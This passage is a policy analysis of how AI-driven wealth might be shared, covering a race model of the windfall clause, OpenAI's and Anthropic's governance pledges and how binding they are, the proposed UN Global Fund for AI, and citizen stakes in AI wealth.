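Each company in the model has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a company down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the company with the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every company with nothing. A company values its own safe victory at 1 and a rival's at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards rivals. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

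When all the companies know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader's safety is:

- Δ/e, if its lead is smaller than e
- 1, if its lead is e or more

A close rival forces the leader to cut corners, and to cut more of them when losing is worse. The clause makes losing less bad because the winner gives away a fraction τ of the prize, and every company values a donated dollar at 1 − d times a dollar of its own profit, where d measures how much it dislikes giving the money away. If the winner gives away everything, the outcome is worth 1 − d times the prize to every company whoever wins, so nobody gains by cutting corners and the race is completely safe.

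Companies will sign if 1 − d is more than they expect to get from racing. With two companies, μ = 2 and e = 0.5, the average risk of disaster without a clause is 23% and each company's expected payoff is about 0.58, so they will promise the whole prize if they value a donated dollar at 58 cents or more. With five companies, the risk rises to 45% and the expected payoff falls to 0.33, so 33 cents is enough. They would then sign even if they preferred a rival's win to donating the money, because the race is so dangerous that almost any safe outcome is better.

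Bova and colleagues also conclude that companies would rarely want to withdraw after learning who is ahead. They base this on their finding that companies negotiating at that stage can often still find a clause that suits everyone. Suppose two companies have e = 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.25. Without a clause, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.5. If both companies value a donated dollar at 60 cents, a promise to give away 62.5% of the prize would make the race completely safe and raise the leader's payoff from 0.5 to 0.75.

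But a company that is willing to sign a new clause may not want to keep an old one. A leader ahead by 0.5 or more would be completely safe without a clause, so any clause only costs it money. By the model's formulas, this happens in 56% of two-company races with these values. If both companies had promised the whole prize in advance and valued a donated dollar at 60 cents, the leader would be better off with no clause in about 72% of races. With five companies, the figure falls to 44%.

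Under the model, a company therefore has good reasons to sign the clause but weaker reasons to stay in it. The model also assumes that the winner pays, but getting the winner to pay is the simplest form of the [commitment problem](#).

The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so any one of them can block it. The model also assumes a single winner, a disaster that hurts all companies equally, and a prize that the winner can divide like money. If companies want to come first because of the power it would bring, they would still have much of their reason to race after agreeing to give away profits.

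### Who controls the donations

Larks, a pseudonymous forum writer, argues in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* (2023) that the clause could make racing worse. Suppose a chief executive owns 10% of a company. Without a clause, she can spend 10% of the profits. If the company has to donate half its profits and she chooses the causes, she gets 5% for herself and directs another 50%. She cannot spend the donations on herself, but many very rich people care more about politics than luxuries. Her rivals would have more to fear from losing, because a competitor whose politics they detest could spend trillions promoting those politics. They would also earn less as ordinary investors in the winning company, because part of its profits would be donated.

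This challenges the assumption in Bova and colleagues' model that winners and losers value the donations equally. If the winner values the donated money as much as its own profits, and the losers don't care whether the winner donates the money or keeps it, the clause leaves the gap between winning and losing unchanged. If the losers hate the winner's causes, the clause widens the gap.

One commenter replied that the chief executive would not control the money, because the distributors in the GovAI report are independent of the company. Larks answered that he knew of no company that had set up a binding trust of this kind, and that a company's managers would have a great deal of say in the design of any such trust. Another commenter asked whether oversight by the board would help. Larks thought it would stop only gross abuses, because many technology founders hold extra votes or fill their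 boards with friends.

His own remedy is for all the companies to name the same beneficiaries in advance, for example by promising equal cash payments to everyone. That would largely answer the objection, since the money would go to the same people whichever company won. But it would also rule out offering companies some influence over how the distributor spends the money, which was one of the inducements O'Keefe and colleagues considered.

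### From voluntary promises to taxes

An organisation called the Windfall Trust has since taken its name from the proposed trust for all humanity. Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* describes the original plan for a trust that would hold the money from windfall clauses and pay a basic income, starting with the poorest people and gradually raising the minimum. The organisation now helps governments and other institutions prepare for the economic effects of advanced AI, according to *Adrian Brown*, IACC's profile of the trust's chief executive. The policy options it has published include retraining workers and giving people capital, according to IFOW's *Windfall Policy Atlas*.

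In his proposal *The Intelligence Dividend*, Jason, a product manager who says he is not an economist, writes that the clause has "mostly sat on the shelf" and tries to revive it by attaching it to something that could start immediately.

The more prominent proposals of 2026 are for taxes. In June, Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs its AI* that the AI company Anthropic had proposed a tax on itself to pay for the jobs its technology destroys. In the same month, US Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on the largest American AI companies, payable in shares (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*).

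A tax does not depend on the likely winners volunteering, and it can take effect before anyone earns a windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues supported taxation for such reasons, but they doubted that any government would tax an AI windfall and share it with the whole world. Sanders's fund would make its yearly payments to Americans.

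## What has become of the pledges AI companies have made?

In 2019 OpenAI promised to cap its investors' returns and give anything above the cap to a nonprofit, much like a windfall clause. In October 2025 the company replaced that promise with an ordinary shareholding for the nonprofit.

### OpenAI's cap on investors' returns

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. By 2019 its leaders expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, and they knew of no legal structure that would let them raise it and still put the mission first. They created one, which OpenAI (2019) called a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could receive returns up to a cap that each had negotiated, and everything above the caps would go to the nonprofit, which also controlled the company. The cap for the first investors was 100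 times their investment, and OpenAI expected to set lower caps in later rounds.

In TechCrunch's example, someone who invested $10 million would reach the cap after receiving $1 billion. If the investment returned $5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $4 billion. If it returned $100 billion, the nonprofit would get 99%. As with the rising rates of a windfall clause, the public's share would grow with the company's success. But 100 times is a very high threshold, so the company could be very successful without its investors giving up anything.

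OpenAI said that if it succeeded, it expected to create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe its investors and staff. To protect the nonprofit's claim to the rest, only board members without a financial stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions about payouts. The company also warned that it might change the arrangement "as the world changes".

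OpenAI may have loosened its cap on investors' profits well before 2025. The forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites press reports from 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the original investment would reach about 620 times after ten years and 3,800 times after twenty. An investor still below the cap in 2025 would reach it only if the investment then grew faster than 20% a year. OpenAI also negotiated caps separately with each investor, so an outsider who knew only the figure of 100 could not work out how much the nonprofit stood to receive.

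### What the nonprofit received instead

OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024 and worked with her California counterpart, Rob Bonta. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused them of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. By then the company had already announced, in May, that the nonprofit would keep control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders' interests.

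The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes this change to prompting by the two attorneys general. The office is describing its own work, but OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, also acknowledged that the company made several changes because of the talks.

The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. All of them now own ordinary shares with no cap on returns. The foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI calls this additional stake "significant" but does not give its size.

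A simplified comparison shows what the foundation gave up. Suppose that the caps allowed investors and employees to receive $1 trillion in total, and that the nonprofit got nothing until they had received all of it. The $1 trillion is only an illustration, and the last column leaves out the warrant.

| Total paid to all owners | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
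|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $20 trillion | $19 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

Whatever the caps' total was, a 26% stake gives the nonprofit more than the caps would have until the company has paid out about 1.35 times that total, and less after that. A charity that wants to fund medical research soon could reasonably prefer the shares. But the cap mattered most if AGI made the company's owners extremely rich, and in that case the nonprofit would now receive far less, though the warrant would make up some of the difference.

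Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, argued that OpenAI's new structure was simpler and gave the nonprofit "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". OpenAI also said the structure would make it easier to raise capital and keep staff. The foundation announced an initial $25 billion commitment to health research and to protecting society against AI risks, but Taylor gave no schedule for spending it.

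### What the attorneys general required

Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. The attorney general could therefore object on humanity's behalf and go to court.

Jennings agreed not to oppose the restructuring only after OpenAI accepted conditions. The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. A committee of the nonprofit's board can stop the release of a model even if it meets the company's own risk limits.

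California's Attorney General secured similar terms in a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which neither side can end alone. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission or the loss of its own right to appoint directors. A San Francisco court would hear any dispute.

The conditions protect the nonprofit's control much more than the public's share of the wealth. Neither attorney general restored the cap or set a minimum amount that the foundation must give away. But the nonprofit keeps its control only while it holds a special class of shares, which its own board can give up. California would have three weeks to review such a decision, but the memorandum does not explicitly give the state a right to veto it.

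When OpenAI's restructuring closed, seven of the foundation's eight directors were also directors of the company. OpenAI promised to reduce that number to six within a year. CalMatters' *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* reports that experts and advocates worry the for-profit company could end up in charge in practice. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did try once, in November 2023, when it used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was back within days after most of the staff threatened to leave.

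Private litigation had less effect on the 2025 plan. Elon Musk, a co-founder who left the nonprofit's board in 2018, sued OpenAI over its move away from charity. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to halt the restructuring while his case continued.

OpenAI has since prepared to sell shares to the public. Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported that the company had filed confidentially in June 2026 but had not decided on the timing. By October, Altman had ruled out a listing that year as "ill-advised" amid concern about AI safety, according to NPR's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thinks the company will be ready in 2027, according to Sostav's *OpenAI будет готова к выходу на IPO в 2027 году*. A listing would make the cap even harder to restore,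 because thousands of new shareholders would have bought uncapped shares.

### A contract that depended on AGI

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest investor, was originally meant to exclude AGI. In 2019 Microsoft became OpenAI's preferred partner for commercialising technology "short of A.G.I." (Fortune, 2019). Brockman said then that OpenAI could decline to license any technology if licensing it would harm the mission. OpenAI later said that its board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and that Microsoft's licence would not cover AGI.

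The clause became a bigger problem as more money came to depend on it. Microsoft invested more than $13 billion and reportedly had a claim to about 49% of OpenAI's profits, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's board could cut off Microsoft's access to new models by declaring that AGI had arrived, although there was no agreed test for AGI. OpenAI had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had a financial reason to dispute the declaration.

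The two companies rewrote the clause as part of the October 2025 restructuring. Under the new terms, as Fortune (2025) describes them, an independent panel must verify any claim to have reached AGI. Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including models that qualify as AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's research methods end when the panel verifies AGI or in 2030, whichever comes first. OpenAI also agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In return, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing power and accepted a structure that made it easier for OpenAI to raise money.

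An independent panel is a better judge of AGI than a board with money at stake, but much less now depends on its decision. Microsoft can use OpenAI's models both before and after AGI, so the AGI clause no longer keeps OpenAI's most powerful system from its largest investor. The two attorneys general do not mention the clause in their published conditions. The clause was supposed to serve humanity, but only OpenAI and Microsoft were parties to the contract, so they could give it up once both preferred other terms.

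### Anthropic's trust and its founders' pledges

Anthropic, a public benefit corporation that former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021, set out to protect its mission by changing who chooses its directors. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special share that pays nothing but carries the right to elect directors, at first a few and eventually a majority (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Anthropic designed the trust for five trustees with no financial interest in the company, so they could weigh the public's interests against those of shareholders.

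The trust's majority has been less secure in practice. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the trust had the right to fill four of the seven board seats in early October 2026, but one of the four was vacant. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

Later that month Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. The trust will still elect most of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). But the company will give its seven founders a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Employees will get special shares with votes on a few matters. The blogger thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust.

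KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic says it gave the founders so much power because they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The filing also allows for the trust's special share to disappear, in order to keep "long-term flexibility". If that happened, directors would still have to follow the company's public purpose, but the trust could no longer choose them. Outsiders cannot fully judge how likely that is, because Anthropic has not published the trust agreement. A forum writer, loops, presumes that the agreement lets a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust.

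These arrangements make it harder for investors to push the company to put profit above everything else. They also leave a small group of insiders with a lot of power, which is a risk if the aim is to keep power divided.

Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company matches shares that employees pledge to charity. The founders together held about 1.7 billion shares at the end of September 2026, based on figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. In October the company added its own fund. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the fund would start with 5% of the company's shares and could receive another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. If each 50% rise is measured from the previous step, a tenfold rise in value could bring the fund to 15%.

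The fund and the pledges together cover roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares, according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the low end of those NPR cites, those shares would be worth about $300 billion, including $75 billion in the new fund.

Anthropic owns the fund outright, unlike the windfall clause's distributor. The company says this lets it choose between grants to charities and direct payments to people, such as workers who lose out from AI. It has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations. But the board decides whether to add the extra 2%, and a fund that Anthropic owns is unlikely to sue Anthropic for failing to pay.

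### Who could release the companies from their promises

| Promise | What makes it binding | Who can change it | Position in late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's profit cap | Contracts with investors | OpenAI and its investors, if the attorneys general do not object | Replaced in 2025 |
| The nonprofit's control of OpenAI | The company's charter and terms agreed with two states | The nonprofit's board, after notice to California | In force |
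| The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion | A public announcement | The foundation's board | No published schedule |
| Limits on Microsoft's rights to AGI | A contract | OpenAI and Microsoft | Mostly removed in 2025 |
| The Anthropic trust's board majority | The company's charter and an unpublished trust agreement | The trust, or perhaps founders and employees together | In force, with new founder votes planned |
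| Anthropic's 5% fund | A company commitment that needs stockholders' approval | Anthropic's board | Announced in October 2026 |
| The founders' 80% | A personal pledge | Each founder | Pledged |

So far the large sums are shareholdings and stated intentions, and neither company's announcement reports any payment from them to the public. OpenAI's announcement mentions a separate $50 million fund, and Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's economic effects. A court might not enforce the founders' pledge unless somebody had already acted on it.

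A promise that depends only on a company's own policy can disappear faster, because the company can change it without anyone else's consent. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. According to thezvi's reading of Anthropic's share filing, the company likewise thinks a wider slowdown would achieve little unless the whole industry joined in. The reasoning may be sound, but the pledge failed under competition, when it would have mattered most.

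The White House accord of September 2026 has more signatories but is no more binding, because it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

The attorneys general achieved more because OpenAI, which had chosen in 2015 to become a Delaware nonprofit, could not safely complete its restructuring while two states might challenge it in court. They used this leverage to save the nonprofit's formal control, but not the public's claim to the largest profits. Their influence was greatest before they agreed not to object. A company that no longer needed investors, a stock market listing or a state's approval would have much less reason to accept such conditions.

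## How would a global fund share AI's gains between countries?

Delaware and California could bargain with OpenAI because the company needed their consent. Most governments have no such leverage over any AI developer. The United Nations has proposed a Global Fund for AI for the poorest of them, which would pay for computing power, data and training. The fund would not give them a share of the profits from AGI, and it still had no named donors when a UN summit discussed it in November 2026.

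### What the fund would buy

An advisory body to the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed a fund "to put a floor under the AI divide" in the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The fund would give every region at least the means to adapt AI models to local needs and join international projects. UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact in the month the report was published, but they did not create the fund. They instead asked Guterres to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" (quoted in the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*).

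Guterres replied in July 2025 with the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*, which sorts countries into five tiers. Countries in tier 0 have little computing power, unreliable electricity and usually no national AI strategy. Countries in tier 4 train their own large models. The fund would start by moving countries from tier 0 to tier 1, where universities or government institutions have basic computing equipment and a few hospitals, schools or farms are trying out AI. Guterres estimates that $1–3 billion could do this for a group of countries within two to four years.

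The UN classes 92 countries as vulnerable because they are least developed, landlocked or small islands. Dividing $3 billion equally among them would give each about $33 million, or $8–16 million a year. A government could use that to train officials, collect data in local languages and rent a modest amount of computing power. It would still be too weak to refuse a demand from a country with AGI, so the fund would do very little to keep power divided.

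### What governments have agreed so far

Guterres asked for the full $3 billion in February 2026 at a summit in New Delhi, the first of the large AI summits to be held in the Global South (South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact*, 2026). He told the delegates that the sum was less than 1% of a single technology company's annual revenue (United Nations' *Secretary-General, at AI Impact Summit, Urges $3 Billion in Investment*). EnterpriseAM reports that the summit's declaration promoted voluntary initiatives such as the "Trusted AI Commons", and experts quoted by Dawn criticised it for offering these instead of concrete pledges. Investors pledged $250 billion at the same summit for AI infrastructure in India.

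In July, delegates from 163 countries met in Geneva for the first session of a yearly forum that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025 (United Nations, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). Before the meeting, the Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) suggested that governments agree on a framework for shared computing power, with a voluntary trust fund or a system of credits. The session instead produced an 18-page summary by its two co-chairs (Center on International Cooperation, *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance*, 2026). The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs saw agreement emerging. One is that poorer countries need sustained investment in computing power, data and skills, but the list does not mention the proposed trust fund.

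The United States has shown little interest in giving the UN a larger role. In September its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026)).

Guterres tried again at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November. The closing declaration sought about $3 billion in initial pledges but contained no firm financial commitments, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. The fund is still only a proposal, but a network of 27 centres for training and cooperation exists in five regions, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will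 have to raise the money.

Other bodies have announced far larger sums. In 2025, the Global AI Summit on Africa resolved to create a $60 billion fund. But according to the United Nations report, several such announcements did not make clear where the money would come from. Even if the African fund reached all 54 countries on the continent, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might receive nothing from the money announced by then.

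### Three billion dollars, for scale

The UN's target is far smaller than the sums a windfall clause is meant to capture, or than what investors already put into AI. AI companies attracted $258.7 billion in venture capital in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *61% of the world's venture capital now goes to AI* (2026). The table uses a world product of $120 trillion a year.

| Amount | Total | Per person alive | Multiple of the UN target |
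|---|---|---|---|
| UN target for the fund, paid once | $3 billion | $0.36 | 1 |
| Venture capital for AI in 2025 | $258.7 billion | $31 | 86 |
| Yearly payment under GovAI's windfall clause by a company earning 2% of world product | $251 billion | $30 | 84 |
| 1% of world product | $1.2 trillion | $145 | 400 |

The fund's small size is a poor criticism of it given its own aims, because a country with unreliable electricity could not sensibly spend hundreds of times more on AI in four years. But the fund is too small to serve as a plan for sharing the wealth that AGI might bring.

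### Who would pay, and by what formula

Governments and charitable foundations would provide most of the money, and each would decide how much to give. The United Nations report also suggests that large technology platforms donate 0.01–0.05% of the value of relevant transactions. Raising $3 billion this way would require $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate, or $30 trillion at the lower rate.

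This comes closest to giving poor countries a stake in AI's success, because the contribution would grow with the digital economy. But the rate is so low that growth would not help much. Even applied to a sum as large as the world's current annual output, 0.05% would raise $60 billion a year, or about $7 per person.

Guterres's model for the AI fund is a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, a global health agency. At that pace, the AI fund would need more than 20 years to reach $3 billion. It would probably take even longer, because France and several other countries impose the ticket charge by law, while technology companies could stop donating at any time. A company that gave nothing would also have slightly lower costs than rivals that donated.

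He also considers debt relief, in which a creditor would cancel part of what a poor country owes and the country would spend the same amount on AI. This needs no new donation, but it helps only countries whose creditors are willing to forgive debt, and the money might do more good in clinics.

### What happened to the climate pledges

The Green Climate Fund, which countries created in 2010 to help poorer ones cut emissions and adapt to a warmer climate, also depends on voluntary contributions. Donors pledged about $10.3 billion for its first period, including $3 billion from the United States, the largest pledge. The United States had paid $1 billion of its pledge when President Trump stopped the payments in 2017. It paid another $1 billion under President Biden in 2023 and promised a further $3 billion that December. In 2025, with Trump back in office, it cancelled the unpaid $4 billion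 of the $6 billion it had promised, and it left the fund in January 2026.

The recipients could do nothing about it. Developing countries hold half of the 24 seats on the fund's board, a much larger share than in most financial institutions, but board members have a say only over money the fund receives. Rich countries also missed a wider promise, made in 2009, to mobilise $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020. By the OECD's count, they first reached that level in 2022, and much of the money was loans.

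Voluntary funds can do better than this. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002, an average of nearly the AI fund's whole target each year. The United Nations report also describes a way to make pledges harder to abandon. Donors to Gavi, the vaccine alliance, made legally binding promises to pay over 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank sold bonds backed by those promises. Gavi could spend the money at once, which nearly doubled its funding in the first five years. A donor that stops paying breaks a legal obligation that bondholders rely on, and governments that borrow in the same markets have reason to keep bondholders' trust. Guterres suggests "AI development bonds" on this model. They would need donors willing to make binding promises, and the AI fund has not yet found donors willing to make even an ordinary pledge.

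### Money, chips, access or shares

Money may not be the most useful thing to share. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), a GovAI paper by Claire Dennis and colleagues, compares sharing money with sharing the resources that go into AI, such as computing power and data, and with sharing access to finished AI systems. It also distinguishes between sharing to speed up development in poor countries, sharing to let those countries decide their own technological future, and sharing to win partners for international rules on AI.

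These aims favour different kinds of help. Cheap access to the best models might do most for a country's economy, but it would leave the country relying on a foreign company. Chips within its borders would make it more independent, but they would cost more and the models would be worse. Shares in AI companies would do little for its people's skills, but they would grow in value if AGI made those companies extraordinarily rich.

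| What a country receives | What it can do with it | How the provider can take it back | Effect of an AGI windfall on its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Spend it on its own priorities | Stop the next payment | None, unless payments rise with profits |
| Chips in the country | Run and adapt models without asking anyone | Refuse repairs and newer chips | Uncertain, since computing may be worth more but old chips fall behind |
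| Access to models over the internet | Use the best systems immediately | Switch off the account | Rises with the quality of the models, while access lasts |
| Shares in AI companies | Collect dividends or sell | Dilute, tax or seize the shares | Rises with profits |

The United Nations report concentrates on money and computing power. Companies could supply computing credits or courses at or below cost, and a matching service would direct these to countries that ask for them. In return, the companies would gain access to new markets and skilled workers, but a country's engineers could end up knowing how to work only with its first large AI supplier. Participants at the Bridgetown summit proposed that neighbouring countries share pools of AI chips (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). Sharing would lower the cost for each country and give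 the group more bargaining power with suppliers, but the government hosting the chips could cut off the others.

Guterres does not propose that the fund hold shares in the leading AI companies, although this would do the most to increase the money it could share. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, $3 billion would buy 0.2% of Anthropic. If the company's value then rose tenfold, the stake would be worth $30 billion without anyone renewing a pledge. A state that wanted its companies to share their gains abroad could give the fund stakes in several of them before anyone knows which will win. The remaining danger is that the companies' home government could tax the shares heavily or seize them once they became valuable.

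### Who would decide

A steering committee would run the UN fund, with seats for donors, UN agencies, representatives of recipient countries and others. Independent experts would assess proposals, and the fund would publish its contributions and decisions. The United Nations report leaves out how the committee would divide votes, and that division would determine whether donors control the money.

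Recipients would often have to meet milestones before receiving more money. The AIDS fund works this way, and Guterres wants AI grants to do the same. For debt relief, he suggests milestones such as building a minimum of computing infrastructure, training a set number of specialists or adopting a national strategy. Milestones protect donors against waste, but the number of trained specialists is weak evidence of whether a country can use AI well, and a government can adopt a strategy without carrying it out. According to his report, many countries with AI strategies have no clear plan for implementing them.

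Donors who control a fund could also use it to advance their foreign policy. Giving recipients equal votes would reduce this risk but make some donors less willing to pay. The AIDS fund is somewhat reassuring, since it has raised large sums with recipient governments and affected communities on its board. But its donors were paying for medicines, and donors may insist on more control over a technology with military uses.

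### Benefits in exchange for safety rules

Cullen O'Keefe, who led the work on the windfall clause, makes a much larger bargain out of such conditions in *Chips for Peace* (2024), an essay for the publication Lawfare. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology while keeping nuclear material out of weapons. O'Keefe would have the United States and its allies make three commitments:

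- to regulate their own development and use of the most advanced AI;
- to share the benefits of safe AI widely, especially with countries that would otherwise gain little;
- to act together so that countries outside the agreement cannot undercut it, for example by controlling exports of chips.

The commitments depend on one another. A country that limits its own AI development gives up some chance of leading, so it will want assurance that it will benefit from what others build. Countries that share their technology will want assurance that nobody is using it to build something dangerous. Neither group would accept limits for long if an outsider could buy the same chips and overtake them.

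The UN fund would require much less. Recipients of computing power would have to respect "shared normative commitments", but the United Nations report does not require countries to accept limits on their own advanced AI in return for help. Countries in tier 0 have no advanced AI to limit, so such a condition would mean little to them at present. *Chips for Peace* suits countries rich enough to build their own powerful systems, or to host the data centres of companies that want to avoid regulation.

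The offer also has to be hard to get elsewhere. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) points out that advanced chips and computing infrastructure remain concentrated mainly in the United States and China. A country that disliked American conditions could ask China for chips instead. The bargain would work best if the two powers agreed on the conditions, or if one of them kept a long lead in chips. Otherwise, each might lower its safety requirements to win partners.

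Sharing can also spread the dangerous capabilities that the rules are meant to contain. Canada supplied India with a research reactor on the assurance that it would be used peacefully, and India used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear test in 1974. The UN fund carries little of this risk, because its recipients would mostly adapt models that anyone can already download. The risk is much greater if members share frontier models or large numbers of chips.

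A global fund could give countries access to AI over the internet, so that the provider can watch for misuse and block it. But the provider could also cut off a government for how it votes at the UN. Chips in the recipient's own country are harder to withdraw as a punishment, although their misuse is also harder to prevent. A treaty could make political punishment less likely by requiring several members, including some recipients, to approve any withdrawal of access. That would slow the response to an emergency, and the company running the model might obey its own government anyway.

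Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said in Bridgetown that her government should be able to shut down any AI system it buys, and that this should be a condition of the purchase, Berliner Zeitung reports. An off switch would protect Barbados from a system that misbehaved, but not from a supplier withdrawing a system that its banks and hospitals relied on. To guard against that, Barbados would need a second supplier or the skills to run an open model itself. Paying for those skills may be the best use of a small fund.

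At the same summit, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, proposed making market access conditional on agreeing to a set of safety principles, which 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Countries without their own chips could help offer this incentive because they have customers. One small country's market is worth little to a company, but a large group of such markets might matter. Many of these countries would be new to such negotiations. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the Geneva meeting had never before taken part in a debate on AI.

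### A claim on wealth that does not exist yet

The UN fund would give countries useful things now, such as computers and courses, even if AI never made anybody extraordinarily rich. A claim on a windfall would give them nothing unless that happened, but it might then pay for far more.

A claim on a future windfall is hard to compare with cash because its value depends heavily on how likely the windfall is. In O'Keefe and colleagues' example, the company's promise would be worth less than a quarter of the UN target if the windfall had a 1% chance of happening in the distant future, and 192 times the target if it had a 20% chance of happening within five years. A donor who thinks a windfall unlikely should find the claim cheaper to give than $3 billion in cash, while a poor country that thinks one likely should much prefer the claim if it expects to be paid. Bonds like Gavi's cannot turn the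 claim into cash because they rely on predictable payments, and a windfall is unpredictable.

Under Bostrom's "common good principle", a state would share any output above 90% of the world's total. If AGI raised world product tenfold, to $1,200 trillion a year, and one state produced 95% of it, that state would owe $60 trillion a year, or about $7,200 per person worldwide at today's population. If it produced 90%, it would owe nothing, although the rest of the world would be producing as much as the whole world does now. A state could therefore become overwhelmingly powerful without owing anything, and a state far enough above the threshold to owe trillions would be the hardest to force to pay.

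No government has offered to sign anything like this. The closest promises come from companies, and most of them let the company or its foundation decide who benefits. As a practical step, a company could name a global fund as the recipient of its windfall, so that an institution with experience in spending money across borders would be ready when the windfall came. GovAI's report made a similar argument for small early payments. The UN fund would need a different design to do this, because Guterres suggests giving it a time limit and closing it once it has met its goals, so it might no longer exist by the time a windfall arrived.

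## Would giving every citizen a stake also give citizens power?

The UN's fund would help governments, while other proposals would give each person a stake in AI's wealth, usually within a single country. A large enough stake would make everyone better off, but it would give people power only if they could use it to influence whoever runs the AI systems. Under most plans that politicians and companies discussed in 2026, the government would hold the shares and citizens would receive payments.

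### Four kinds of stake

The simplest kind of stake is a cash income, where the government taxes the owners of AI systems and pays every citizen the same amount. With a public wealth fund, the government owns shares in companies and either pays out the dividends or spends them on public services. The government could also give each person their own company shares or some computing power. OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested on a podcast in 2024 that everyone might receive part of the computing power that runs a future model, to use, sell or give away.

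Phil Trammell and Anson Ho of the research organisation Epoch AI argue in *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026) that the main question about such plans is how far they give people control of the capital as well as the income from it. People who receive cash can influence companies only by voting for politicians who tax and regulate them. A wealth fund adds a shareholder's rights, which continue even if a company moves abroad. People who own shares personally can vote those shares and collect the dividends without going through the government.

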